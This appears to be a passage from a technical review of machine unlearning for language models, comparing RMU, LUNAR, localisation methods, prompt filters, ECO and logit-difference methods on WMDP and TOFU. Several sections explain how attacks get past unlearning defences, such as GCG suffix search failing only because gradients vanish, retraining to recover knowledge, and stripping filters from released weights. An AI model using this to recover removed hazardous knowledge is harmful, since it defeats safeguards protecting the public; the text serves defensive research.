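| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| with LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| with SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| with SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| with RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| with RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
| with RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 8.17 |

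Guessing gives 25% on the first three tests. MT-Bench rates a model's conversation from 1 to 10, and by this measure Zephyr could barely hold a conversation after unlearning with LLMU or SCRUB. RMU brought all three models' accuracy on the targeted knowledge most of the way down to chance, while lowering their MMLU scores by at most two points. In early 2024 no other method came close to removing this much knowledge with so little loss on MMLU.

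To find out whether RMU had removed the knowledge, Nathaniel Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the right answer from a model's activations, on half the questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and the researchers concluded that RMU does more than hide information superficially. But probes use only activations, which RMU scrambles by design, so they could miss knowledge that remains in the weights. In Zephyr-7B, RMU leaves 29 of the 32 layers unchanged, and any hazardous facts stored in them are presumably still there.

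A failed attack on Yi-34B is similarly weak evidence that unlearning removed the knowledge. The attack used GCG, a program that searches for a string of tokens that will make a model give a chosen answer. On each of two prompts, GCG succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the model unlearned with CUT, an earlier version of RMU, was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. GCG decides which tokens to try by calculating how each change would affect the model's output. Dang and colleagues point out that if layer 7 produces the same vector whatever the prompt, this calculation gives values close to zero and the search has nothing to guide it. The attack therefore fails whether or not the later layers still hold the knowledge. An attacker who can retrain the model doesn't face this obstacle.

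### Why a fixed scale fails in deeper layers

Activations tend to grow as they pass through the network, because each layer adds to its input. Dang and colleagues ran RMU on every layer of Zephyr-7B from layer 3 to the last, always with $c = 6.5$. It worked in layers 3 to 10 and largely failed from layer 11 onwards.

In the early layers, activations on hazardous text were shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. In the deeper layers they were already longer. To minimize the loss for an activation of length 20, for example, three layers would have to turn it to a new direction and shrink it to about a third of its size, which means cancelling much of what the earlier layers contributed. In practice, the lengths in the deeper layers did not change and the forget loss did not converge.

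A disturbance also has less effect further up the network. Dang and colleagues added the same noise $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ to an average activation $\hat h$ and measured how far it changed the output of the layers above, written $g$:

$$\Phi = \frac{\|g(\hat h + \boldsymbol{\xi}) - g(\hat h)\|^2}{\|g(\hat h)\|^2}.$$

This ratio fell with depth in Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. A deeper layer therefore needs a larger shift in its activations to produce the same confusion, but a fixed $c$ gives a smaller shift relative to their size.

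Their correction, adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed scale with a multiple of the activation's own original length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\Big\|h_{\text{updated}}(x_f) - \beta\,\|h_{\text{frozen}}(x_f)\|\,\mathbf{u}\Big\|_2^2.$$

With $\beta = 5$, the value used for the reported results, an activation of length 20 gets a target of length 100. The target is always longer than the activation, so training can proceed by lengthening the activation. In layers 11 to 31, adaptive RMU lowered accuracy by an average of 15.6% on the biology questions and 9.6% on the cybersecurity questions, compared with the original method.

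At layer 7, where RMU already worked, the gain is less clear. Biology accuracy fell from 28.8% to 23.7%, which is indistinguishable from guessing on 1,273 questions, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 56.8% to 55.0%. Dang and colleagues had shown that raising $c$ in ordinary RMU has the same two effects. They tried four values of $\beta$ but left $c$ at 6.5, so part of the difference at this layer may come from a larger scale. The practical advantage is that developers no longer have to search for a new scale at every layer, although they must still choose $\beta$ by hand.

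### Newer targets and the scores of 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly changed RMU's target activation. One variant in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) adds random noise to the original activation instead of replacing it. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU disturbs every feature of an activation, including those shared with harmless knowledge, and proposes a selective version.

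*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces RMU's random direction with one that represents a concept. Steering hazardous text towards a direction for truthfulness made Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B unlearn the WMDP material and also improved their results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. RMU's direction is not completely random, because its entries are all positive. Two separate draws therefore lie only about 41 degrees apart, whereas unrestricted random directions in such a large space would be almost at right angles.

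Wizwand's *Knowledge Unlearning on WMDP Bio (test)*, an online leaderboard, gives a set of results from January 2026.

| Method | Biology, % | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 58.1 |
| DUET | 29.4 | 60.6 |
| RMU with retain data | 31.9 | 57.2 |
| SimNPO | 27.1 | 47.4 |
| RMU, no retain data listed | 25.8 | 25.5 |
| NPO with retain data | 63.2 | 57.6 |

DUET has the best combination of scores on this list, but it improves on the 2024 RMU by only about two points in biology and three or four on MMLU. Its MMLU score is also higher than the original model's, although forgetting should not add general knowledge. Refusal training, which removed nothing, raised MMLU by a similar amount, to 60.4%, so the gain may come from how the researchers trained or tested these models.

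Wizwand's *Machine Unlearning on WMDP average of biology and cyber* lists RAd, the method that *Beyond Forgetting* compares with RMU, at an average of 25.0% on Mistral-7B, down from 55.7%. The list gives no MMLU scores, and a score at the level of guessing means little without them. RMU with no retain data listed, for example, falls to the level of guessing on biology and on everything else.

Figures from different papers cannot be safely combined. Fan and colleagues reported 26% on the biology questions for NPO, while the leaderboard lists 63.2%, a difference far larger than that between any two of the leading methods. Forgetting scores on WMDP had almost reached their floor by 2024, so newer methods have had little room to improve on them. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still used RMU and adaptive RMU as its baselines.

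### LUNAR and steering towards a refusal

*LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) moves the activations to a region where the model already responds that it can't answer, instead of scrambling them.

They first collect reference prompts that the model declines. These are either harmful requests, which trigger its safety training, or questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of an imaginary country. They average the activations over the reference prompts and subtract the average over the forget set:

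$$r_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\text{ref}}}\big[a_\ell(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big[a_\ell(x)\big].$$

Training then moves each forget-set activation from $a_\ell(x)$ to $a_\ell(x) + r_\ell$ and keeps retain-set activations unchanged. *TULIP* gives a more general version, which multiplies $r_\ell$ by an adjustable coefficient. LUNAR changes only the matrix that produces the MLP's output in one layer. Because that matrix acts linearly, there is an exact closed-form solution, but it takes a lot of computation, so in practice LUNAR uses ordinary gradient steps.

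Shen and colleagues choose the layer that yields replies closest to a set of good refusals and furthest from refusals that give the wrong reason, such as that the question is dangerous.

RMU sends all hazardous text to one point, whereas LUNAR shifts every activation by the same vector $r_\ell$, which preserves the differences between questions. This may be why its refusals fit what the user asked. When asked for the effective date of a contract between two invented companies, Wnzatj SAS and Jzrcws SA, a model unlearned with LUNAR named both companies and replied that it could not determine the date. But the shift also preserves much of the information, and anyone with access to the activations could in principle undo it by subtracting $r_\ell$.

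Shen and colleagues aim to imitate a retrained model, which they say would openly admit that it doesn't know. But in their own example, the retrained model gave a made-up date, 05-09-2002. By the classical definition, a polite refusal therefore departs from the target, even if most users would prefer it.

Their main score has the same bias:

$$DS = 100\sqrt{\text{ROUGE}_{\text{forget}}^2 + (1-\text{ROUGE}_{\text{retain}})^2}.$$

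Lower scores are better, and a perfect score requires forget-set answers that share no words with the correct ones. A retrained model that makes up plausible answers will usually share a few words with them. LUNAR scored between 2.9 and 11.7 times better than other methods on PISTOL, a benchmark of invented contracts, but this score measures how well the model refuses and provides little evidence about whether the fact has been removed.

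### Searching for the weights that hold a fact

RMU and LUNAR choose a layer because changing it gives good results, whether or not the unwanted facts are stored there. Localisation methods are based on the claim that a fact is stored in a small group of weights. If so, changing only those weights should remove the fact without affecting the rest of the model.

DEPN, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for neurons that hold private information. According to *SIMU* (2025), it scores each neuron by adding up gradients that show how much the neuron contributes to the model's recall of the forget set, then sets the highest-scoring neurons to zero. *SIMU* adds that most experiments with this kind of method used models such as BERT, which fill in missing words, and that it was not well established whether the results carry over to models that generate text from left to right.

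WAGLE scores individual weights. For weight $j$, the score is

$$A_j = \theta_j\,[\nabla \mathcal{L}_f]_j - \frac{1}{\gamma}\,[\nabla \mathcal{L}_r]_j\,[\nabla \mathcal{L}_f]_j.$$

The first term multiplies the weight by the gradient of the forget loss, a common estimate of how much the loss depends on that weight. The second uses the gradient of the retain loss to penalise weights whose change would interfere with other knowledge, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty. The developer then applies an ordinary unlearning method, such as NPO, to the highest-scoring weights. The original procedure selected the top 80%, so it did not confine the changes to a small part of the network.

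MemFlex selects the parts of the network where the forget-set gradient is large and points in a different direction from the retain-set gradient. *To Forget or Not?* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that the model's other knowledge stayed stable throughout unlearning, while competing methods caused severe damage. It attributes this difference to precise localisation.

Sijia Liu and colleagues expected much of this approach in their survey, and three of them, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, went on to write the WAGLE paper. Li, Geng and colleagues rated localisation high on both utility and robustness. There was already some reason for caution, because Hase, Bansal and colleagues had found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that researchers could change a fact by editing weights somewhere other than where existing methods suggested the model stored it. Hase also co-wrote Liu's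 survey.

### Randomly chosen weights do as well

Ren and colleagues report a recent experiment in which changing randomly selected regions of a model worked as well as changing the supposedly right ones. Their description fits *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, posted in May 2025), which used NPO to make two models forget 10% of TOFU's authors. The study updated only value vectors in the MLPs, where facts are commonly thought to be stored. It compared updating the 10% of value vectors that each localisation method ranked most relevant with updating a random 10%.

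Forgetting trades off against retention, so a single test could favour a method that happened to stop at a good moment. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the original and unlearned weights in steps of 5%, from no unlearning to full unlearning, and computed two scores from the resulting models. The first, the trade-off score, is the area under a curve of forgetting against retention. The second is TOFU's forget quality, on a logarithmic scale, at the point where utility has dropped to 95% of its original value. Higher is better for both.

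| How the weights were chosen | Llama 3.1 8B: trade-off | Llama 3.1 8B: forget quality | OLMo 2 7B: trade-off | OLMo 2 7B: forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Strongest activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random choice scored best in every column. The test was slightly unfair to WAGLE and MemFlex, which do not normally select value vectors, so Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with WAGLE's own procedure. Random choice again scored better, with 0.536 against 0.532 on the trade-off and −11.40 against −13.54 on forget quality. In two other variations, WAGLE was ahead by 0.005 on the trade-off but behind on forget quality.

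These results might only mean that the methods had selected the wrong parameters. To test this, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew where the knowledge was stored. They trained a model on the retain set, then on the forget set while allowing only a random 10% of its value vectors to change, so anything it learned about the forgotten authors had to be in those vectors. They then tried to remove that knowledge by updating either the same vectors or a different 10%.

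Knowing the location made almost no difference. With NPO on Llama, the trade-off score was 0.619 for the right vectors and 0.625 for the wrong ones. In 16 comparisons across two models, four unlearning methods and two scores, the right vectors did better in nine and the wrong ones in seven, and no p-value was below 0.3. With only five runs per setting, a small advantage can't be ruled out, but there was clearly no large one.

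Some of these comparisons are weaker evidence than others. Lee and colleagues ran RMU at layer 21 with a scale of 2, which is probably a poor setting given Dang's results. More seriously, none of the models came close to passing TOFU's own test when utility was 95%. Passing requires a p-value of at least 0.05, which has a base-10 logarithm of about −1.3, and the best average logarithm in the controlled experiment was −8.56. Choosing the right location might matter more for a method that worked better.

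When training changed only the wrong vectors, the right ones stayed frozen and kept the information they held about the authors, and the rest of the network learned to counteract them. Lee and colleagues take the equally good scores to mean that a model can unlearn by many routes. The result could equally mean that the scores, which all depend on the model's outputs, cannot distinguish removing a fact from covering it up.

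### Testing whether the right location makes forgetting last

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) studied whether forgotten material comes back, using facts about which sport an athlete plays. It compared ways of locating these facts in the model. Some methods look for the components that most affect the output, while the paper's preferred approach looks for the MLP layers where the model first retrieves the fact. The paper reasons that if the model still retrieves the fact and only its expression is blocked, an attacker may find another way to extract it. The abstract reports a "stark difference" in robustness between the two approaches, which suggests that location can matter, at least for simple facts that researchers have traced by hand.

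Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, came closest to answering Lee's group directly. They created models of 1 and 7 billion parameters and taught them the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only a random 5% of the weights, with no overlap between groups. Training on ordinary text could change all of them. Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set. When each group's share was only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models did not memorise enough.

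The researchers could then measure whether an unlearning method had changed the right weights. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget set's region shows more sign of targeted change than one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515, and MemFlex and the editing method AlphaEdit did no better. Gradient difference scored 0.915 when the researchers specified which weights to change.

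They also measured how much of each forgotten answer the smaller model could still predict, token by token.

| Share of tokens still correct, % | AlphaEdit | MemFlex | SimNPO | Gradient difference on the right weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 63.2 | 36.8 | 17.7 | 1.6 |
| Phone number | 39.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| Birth city | 56.6 | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Driver's licence | 64.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

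Gradient difference is one of the weakest baselines on TOFU, yet here it matched or beat SimNPO on three of the four kinds of detail. Boglioni and colleagues then trained the unlearned models on details of other people and asked for each forgotten detail 200 times. Models that had been changed in the right weights leaked the fewest email addresses, while those unlearned with MemFlex or AlphaEdit leaked many. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, SimNPO resisted the attack just as well without targeting particular weights.

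Both groups therefore agree that the existing localisation methods do not find the right weights, but they disagree on whether finding them would help. The newer study lacks the control that made Lee's so informative, which here would be gradient difference restricted to a random set of weights of the same size. Without it, some of the benefit could come from changing few weights, whichever they are. An experiment combining Lee's random control with Boglioni's attack would settle much of the disagreement.

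Even a favourable result would apply only to knowledge that researchers had deliberately confined. Boglioni and colleagues accept that an ordinary model may not store a memory in any one place, and suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data confine it to chosen weights from the start. For existing models, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) examines which weights to update as a separate question, including whether that choice should change as unlearning proceeds.

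## Inference-time methods, and whether they count as unlearning

Inference-time methods change only what goes into the model or comes out of it, whereas the methods described so far all retrain some part of the network. Most inference-time methods are quick to set up, and one has outscored the leading methods that change the weights on TOFU and WMDP. But the model still holds everything it learned, so researchers disagree about whether to call this unlearning.

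### Wrong labels in the prompt

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, used this ability to counteract individual training examples. Their method suits a model that someone has fine-tuned to label texts, for instance by marking film reviews as positive or negative. To forget one review, the operator builds each prompt in three steps:

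1. Put the review at the start, with the wrong label.
2. Add a few other training examples (two, four or six in the experiments) with their correct labels.
3. Add the user's query.

The wrong label lowers the model's confidence about the forgotten review, and the correct examples stop it from overcorrecting.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the method with a membership inference attack, set to wrongly flag only 1% of unseen examples. In 14 of 16 comparisons on a Bloom model with 1.1 billion parameters, the attack detected fewer forgotten examples after this method than after gradient ascent. The method worked less well when the prompt gave the forgotten example its correct label or mislabelled a different example.

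However, when the model had to forget ten examples from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 60.3%. Each forgotten example also makes every prompt longer, and Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot handle large requests. The operator has to keep the records the model is meant to forget and include them in every prompt, where an attacker might extract them.

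*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that this experiment mostly tested classification rather than knowledge, and that producing wrong answers is not true forgetting. Its own method, as Qiu and colleagues describe it, fine-tunes the model once to recognise special markers around the knowledge it should ignore, and the paper's subtitle says that the models "pretend to forget".

### Instructions and filters

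In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) put an instruction before each of 300 Harry Potter questions, asking the model to answer as if it had never known about the books. This halved Llama-2-7B's familiarity score, though 20 steps of Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning lowered it further. Larger models followed the instruction better. GPT-4 with the instruction seemed less familiar with the books than any of the Llama 2 models, including the fine-tuned ones.

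The same instruction made Llama-2-7B worse at answering unrelated questions. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of common sense, fell from 57.7% to 18.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

An operator can limit such damage by adding an instruction only when a filter flags the question. For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues used Llama-2-7B as the filter. After a preliminary check let through questions unrelated to biology or computer science, they asked the filter whether each remaining question would suit a general college exam in either subject. If not, they told the main model to give a random incorrect answer.

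| Zephyr-7B | Biology, % | Cybersecurity, % | Chemistry, % | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| Instruction with every question | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 46.1 |
| Instruction triggered by a filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 |

The filter prevented most of the damage to MMLU accuracy but left biology accuracy 16 points higher than RMU did. The paper's claim that guardrails can match fine-tuning is therefore too strong here, although the filter suppressed about as much knowledge as the older method SSD and did far less damage.

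On TOFU, the instruction didn't change the model's answers, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the output instead. They gave GPT-4 each answer with a list of the forgotten authors and asked whether the answer contained information about any of them. The filter blocked 92% to 98% of the answers it should have blocked, and the system still answered more than 99% of the retained questions correctly. When Llama-2-7B replaced GPT-4 and the list had ten authors, the system answered only 10% of the retained questions, because the filter blocked nearly everything. A small classifier trained on top of Llama-2-7B raised that figure to 99%. An output filter would not work for WMDP, because the model's answer is a single letter.

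Both guardrails are still used as baselines. *ICCU* (May 2026) tested them in a harder setting, where requests keep arriving and the filter must enforce all of them at once.

### Corrupting the embedding

A fixed refusal hides the answer, but a model retrained without the forgotten material would be unlikely to respond that way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, therefore aimed for "weak unlearning", in which the model's outputs, but not its weights, match those of a retrained model. Their method, ECO, trains a classifier to detect prompts about the forgotten material. It alters the first number in each token's embedding in those prompts, so the model answers a garbled question, and it leaves all other prompts unchanged.

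The strength of the corruption is a single number, $\sigma$. The developer first estimates how a retrained model would score, for example 25% on four-choice questions, and calls the gap between this target and the model's actual score $d$. The method then tries slightly stronger and slightly weaker corruption and moves towards whichever gives the smaller gap:

$$\sigma_{k+1} = \sigma_k - \eta\,\frac{d(\sigma_k+\mu)-d(\sigma_k-\mu)}{2\mu}.$$

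Here $\mu$ is the size of the trial change and $\eta$ controls how far $\sigma$ moves. For example, if the gap is 0.20 with stronger corruption and 0.24 with weaker corruption, $\sigma$ rises. The method runs the model but doesn't compute gradients through it, so it is practical for very large models.

Chris Liu and colleagues tuned $\sigma$ on Zephyr-7B with 100 questions written by GPT-4, then used the same value for other models.

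| Model (parameters) | Biology, % | Cybersecurity, % | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (7 billion) | 64.2 → 24.7 | 43.1 → 24.4 | 58.9 → 58.9 |
| Yi (34 billion) | 76.2 → 25.9 | 56.9 → 25.3 | 72.8 → 72.8 |
| Mixtral (141 billion) | 77.3 → 26.7 | 52.6 → 24.1 | 73.9 → 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2 (236 billion) | 76.5 → 23.2 | 48.9 → 23.8 | 74.7 → 74.7 |

The ECO experiments covered 100 models, many of them far larger than those in most unlearning research. On TOFU, ECO reached almost perfect forget quality with no loss of utility. It could also separate closely related subjects. When RMU made Zephyr forget MMLU's questions on economics, law and physics, accuracy on jurisprudence, which the model was meant to keep, fell from 74.1% to 37.0%, whereas ECO left it unchanged.

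These results depend on the classifier. If it flags no MMLU questions, the model receives all of them intact and its score cannot change. The first version relied on the word "college", which suggests that an unchanged MMLU score may be little evidence of how the method treats harmless questions in another format. The researchers tuned the corruption to produce scores near 25%, so those scores are less surprising than they look. ECO probably leads RMU by so much in chemistry (26.5% against 47.1%) because RMU's inventors never tried to remove chemistry.

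### Subtracting a helper model's scores

ULD (unlearning from logit difference), the method introduced in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, acts on the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. The developer trains a small helper model to know the forget set and nothing else, then subtracts its scores from the main model's:

$$s_{\text{new}} = s_{\text{main}} - \alpha\, s_{\text{helper}}.$$

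The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of forgetting. Suppose the model must forget a biography of Isaac Newton, and a user asks it to complete "Isaac Newton was a famous". With three candidate words and $\alpha = 1$, invented scores might give:

| Next word | Main score | Probability before | Helper score | New score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| physicist | 5 | 84% | 4 | 1 | 9% |
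| writer | 3 | 11% | 0 | 3 | 67% |
| painter | 2 | 4% | 0 | 2 | 24% |

Each word's probability is $e$ raised to the power of its score, divided by the total of these values for all words. For a sentence about Aristotle, the helper should give every word the same score, say 1. Subtracting 1 from every score doesn't change the probabilities, because only the differences between scores affect them.

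The helper's training reverses the usual objectives. The helper learns to minimise the ordinary loss on the forget set and to spread its predictions evenly on the retain set. Unlike gradient ascent, neither objective increases the loss without limit. The retain set also doesn't have to cover everything worth keeping, because the helper has little to subtract on subjects it never learned. For Llama-2-7B, the researchers built the helper from the first eight of the model's 32 layers and trained fewer than 20 million added weights. Each pass through the data took less than a third of the time it took with NPO.

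On TOFU's 5% and 10% tasks, ULD reached forget qualities of 0.73 and 0.48 while utility stayed at 0.62. But on the 10% task, the ROUGE score for the authors the model was meant to remember fell from 98.2% to 85.9%, a loss that the combined utility score does not show. The method also needs extra training data, including paraphrases of the forget set and wrong answers to its questions. Without this data, forget quality on the 10% task was about $10^{-7}$.

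Subtraction can also remove too much. In the example above, $\alpha = 2$ would cut the probability of "physicist" to about 0.2%, perhaps lower than a model never trained on text about Newton would give it. One of the paper's sample answers was that Newton "never existed". With ULD, the model's ROUGE score on Harry Potter passages was 4.6%, below the 9.0% it scored before the researchers fine-tuned it on the books.

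Delta-unlearning, by Huang and colleagues, uses two small models that start out identical. According to Ren and colleagues, the developer trains one of them to unlearn and freezes the other, then adds the difference between their scores to the large model's scores. (Qiu and colleagues say the method requires training both.) The method works on a model whose weights the developer can't see, as long as the output scores are available and all the models divide text into the same tokens. The ULD paper tested a very similar baseline called Offset. With NPO as the unlearning method, Offset passed TOFU's 0.05 threshold on the smallest task but scored below $10^{-4}$ on the other two. This suggests that the small models pass on the faults of whatever method trains them, although the evidence comes from a paper that proposes a competing method.

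### Retrieval and teams of agents

Retrieval-based methods use a searchable store of text outside the model. In one design described by Ren and colleagues, the store holds the forgotten material. If a user's prompt matches something in it, the system adds an instruction to keep that material confidential. Each new unlearning request only requires a new entry, so damage to the model doesn't build up as it does when developers repeatedly change the weights. Ren and colleagues suggest running the search while the model writes its normal answer, so that only users who ask about forgotten material wait for a second answer. GUARD, another method in their survey, retrieves the closest answer in the forget set and stops the model from using that answer's key phrases.

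ALU divides the work among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. One answers the question, the next writes several versions of the answer without the material to be forgotten, a third scores them, and the last combines the best into a final answer. Ren and colleagues report that it resists adversarial prompts well and can handle thousands of targets, but it needs several model calls for every answer.

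*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compares research ideas from people and language models. One of its projects used a similar team of four GPT-4 sessions, which lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 70.9% to 26.3% and MMLU by only about three points. The project's comparison with RMU is doubtful, though, because its version of RMU left cybersecurity accuracy almost unchanged at 48.3%, while other studies report about 28%.

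### Has the model unlearned anything?

Sijia Liu and colleagues argue that input-based methods may not produce genuinely unlearned models and may forget less effectively than methods that change the weights. They compare these methods to defences in adversarial machine learning, which studies inputs designed to fool a model. Some of those defences looked strong because they hid the gradients that standard attacks relied on, but attackers later found ways around them. A filter could give the same false sense of security if evaluators test it only with straightforward questions.

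The warning fairly applies to the guardrail experiments, which assumed curious users who would not try to break the filter. But the analogy fits RMU at least as well, since RMU defeated the GCG attack by leaving it without useful gradients. The survey also cites no direct comparison showing that input-based methods are easier to attack, and elsewhere it cites the same jailbreak papers as evidence against unlearning methods in general. Thaker and colleagues had already argued that nobody had conclusively shown fine-tuning to be more robust than prompting or filtering. Two of ECO's four authors, Chris Yuhao Liu and Yang Liu, also co-wrote the survey.

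Ren and colleagues class these methods as suppression, but reply that suppression may be enough for a deployed service if the model no longer reproduces the material "under expected usage conditions". They still want research on true removal to continue. They note that data protection law may require removal, whereas filtering harmful knowledge may require only controlling the output. This distinction is a questionable guide to security. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon is much more likely to attack a filter than someone curious about a stranger's address, so hazardous knowledge may need the stronger protection.

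Qiu and colleagues emphasise that developers avoid the cost of retraining, can use the same method on many kinds of model, and don't damage the model's general abilities by changing its weights. They also warn that simple guardrails may be vulnerable to attack, and Li and colleagues rate input and output methods low on robustness. The savings are mainly in setup. In-context unlearning lengthens every prompt, ULD runs a second network for every token, and ALU calls several models, so a busy service might eventually spend more on running these methods than on one round of fine-tuning.

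Many of these methods also require the operator to keep the information it has promised to remove. In-context unlearning stores the records, some filters store the names, and ULD creates a second model that specialises in the forgotten text. This may be acceptable for hazardous science, but it is hard to reconcile with a request to erase personal data.

Deletion is much more convincing when the data never entered the weights. Qiu's group describes a method by Muresanu and colleagues that keeps training examples outside the model and clusters them to choose a few representative ones for each prompt. Muresanu and colleagues prove that removing one example will probably leave the clusters unchanged. The operator can then delete it, and the system will usually behave as if the example had never been there. The method meets the classical aim of unlearning, but it can't help with anything the model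 learned in pretraining.

### Hosted models and released weights

Much of the dispute depends on who controls the weights. If a company hosts the model, users who can only send prompts cannot switch off the filter. They can try to trick it, but they could also try to trick a model with altered weights. The output of the whole system is what matters for these users, so ECO's definition of success is reasonable here. Benchmarks such as TOFU and WMDP also test only outputs, so ECO can score almost perfectly on them without changing any weights.

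If the developer releases the weights, users can get the original model back by running it without the filter, the corrupted embeddings or the helper. Qiu and colleagues note that users can likewise deactivate add-on modules to recover the forgotten content. If a method changes the weights, users have to do some work to recover the forgotten content, though a little further training is often enough.

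Thaker and colleagues argue that this second case hardly matters for privacy. Once someone has downloaded a model containing personal data, releasing a new version cannot remove the data from their copy, so unlearning is useful only for models that people access through an interface. This is true of weights that are already public, but a developer may also want to remove personal data before first releasing a model, and a filter would be useless for that.

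"In-Context Unlearning" and "Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs" both suggest using their methods as a temporary measure for hosted models. The operator could block the material soon after a removal request arrives and remove it from the weights when the model is next updated or retrained.

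## How the surveys sort the same methods differently

Liu and colleagues treat negative preference optimization (NPO) as a variant of gradient ascent, Li and colleagues treat it as preference optimization, and Qiu and colleagues list it among losses computed on text. NPO fits all three descriptions. The surveys' classes often don't support the conclusion that their members share the same strengths and weaknesses, though a reader who looks up a class will probably assume they do.

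### Five ways to divide the field

Liu and colleagues sort methods by what the developer changes. Model-based methods alter the weights or the architecture, while input-based methods alter only the prompt. This division shows who can use a method, since a company that rents access to someone else's model usually can't change the weights. Of the 22 earlier studies in the survey's table, only three are input-based. The other 19 range from gradient ascent to switching off single neurons.

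Liu and colleagues make a distinction in passing that may be more useful. Some methods specify what the model should say after unlearning, such as a refusal or a made-up substitute ("Skyball" for "Quidditch"), while gradient ascent and NPO do not. The choice affects what is likely to go wrong. Liu and colleagues warn that substitutes can be hard to tell from hallucinations, and that refusals may spread to harmless questions.

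In *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues sort unlearning methods by where the change happens. Global methods may change any weight, local methods change a chosen subset, architectural methods add layers, and input/output methods treat the model as a black box. This grouping shows what an attacker would have to undo.

The survey also assigns a guarantee to each of 22 methods, and the guarantees follow location exactly. SISA, which retrains part of the system, gets "exact". The other 12 methods that change weights get "approximate", and the nine that add layers or work on inputs and outputs get "weak" or "weak/no". These labels are less informative than they look, because most published methods have no proof that they meet the survey's definition of approximate forgetting. For gradient ascent, "approximate" seems to mean little more than that the method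 changes the weights.

Li and colleagues sort by technique, with four groups:

- direct fine-tuning, which includes gradient ascent, preference optimization and reinforcement learning
- localized parameter modification, which includes RMU and methods that search for the weights holding a fact
- auxiliary models, which use a second model to guide the change
- input/output-based unlearning

This arrangement suits someone who wants to build a method, because neighbouring methods often share formulas. It is less helpful to someone who has to deploy one. The auxiliary group contains both ULD, which subtracts a helper model's scores each time the system writes a word, and RKLD, which uses a helper only during training. RKLD gives each possible next word a target score of

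$$s_{\text{target}} = s_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,\max(0,\; s_{\text{helper}} - s_{\text{original}}),$$

where the helper is a copy of the model that has had extra training on the forget set, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of forgetting. If that training raised a word's score from 5 to 7 and $\alpha$ is 2, the target is 1. If the score fell, the target stays at 5. The main model learns to imitate these targets, and the developer can then discard the helper. A developer who plans to release the weights could therefore use RKLD but not ULD.

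Qiu and colleagues sort methods by when they act: during training, after training or at inference, when people use the model. They then divide the large after-training group by how a method changes the weights and which weights it changes. Any answer to the first question can be combined with any answer to the second. For example, when Lee and colleagues tested localisation, they kept NPO as the loss and varied only the weights it could update. That experiment belongs to two groups at once in Li's scheme, but we can describe it precisely by answering Qiu's two questions.

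The division by time is not always clear, because a developer may prepare a method at one stage and apply it at another. Qiu and colleagues list a technique by Farrell and colleagues under post-training, although they describe it as finding internal features linked to the forget set and holding them at negative values during inference. They list *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* under inference, but it needs a round of fine-tuning first.

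Ren and colleagues sort methods by whether they are intended to erase knowledge from the model (removal-intended) or only to stop the model from expressing it (suppression-intended).

### Four hard cases

NPO and RMU show how far the schemes diverge, and so do two techniques that developers often combine, task vectors and LoRA adapters.

A task vector is the difference between two sets of weights. To remove a behaviour such as toxic writing, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to do more of it, records how each weight moved, and moves the original weights the opposite way:

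$$\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{original}} - \tau.$$

If fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the new model uses 0.47.

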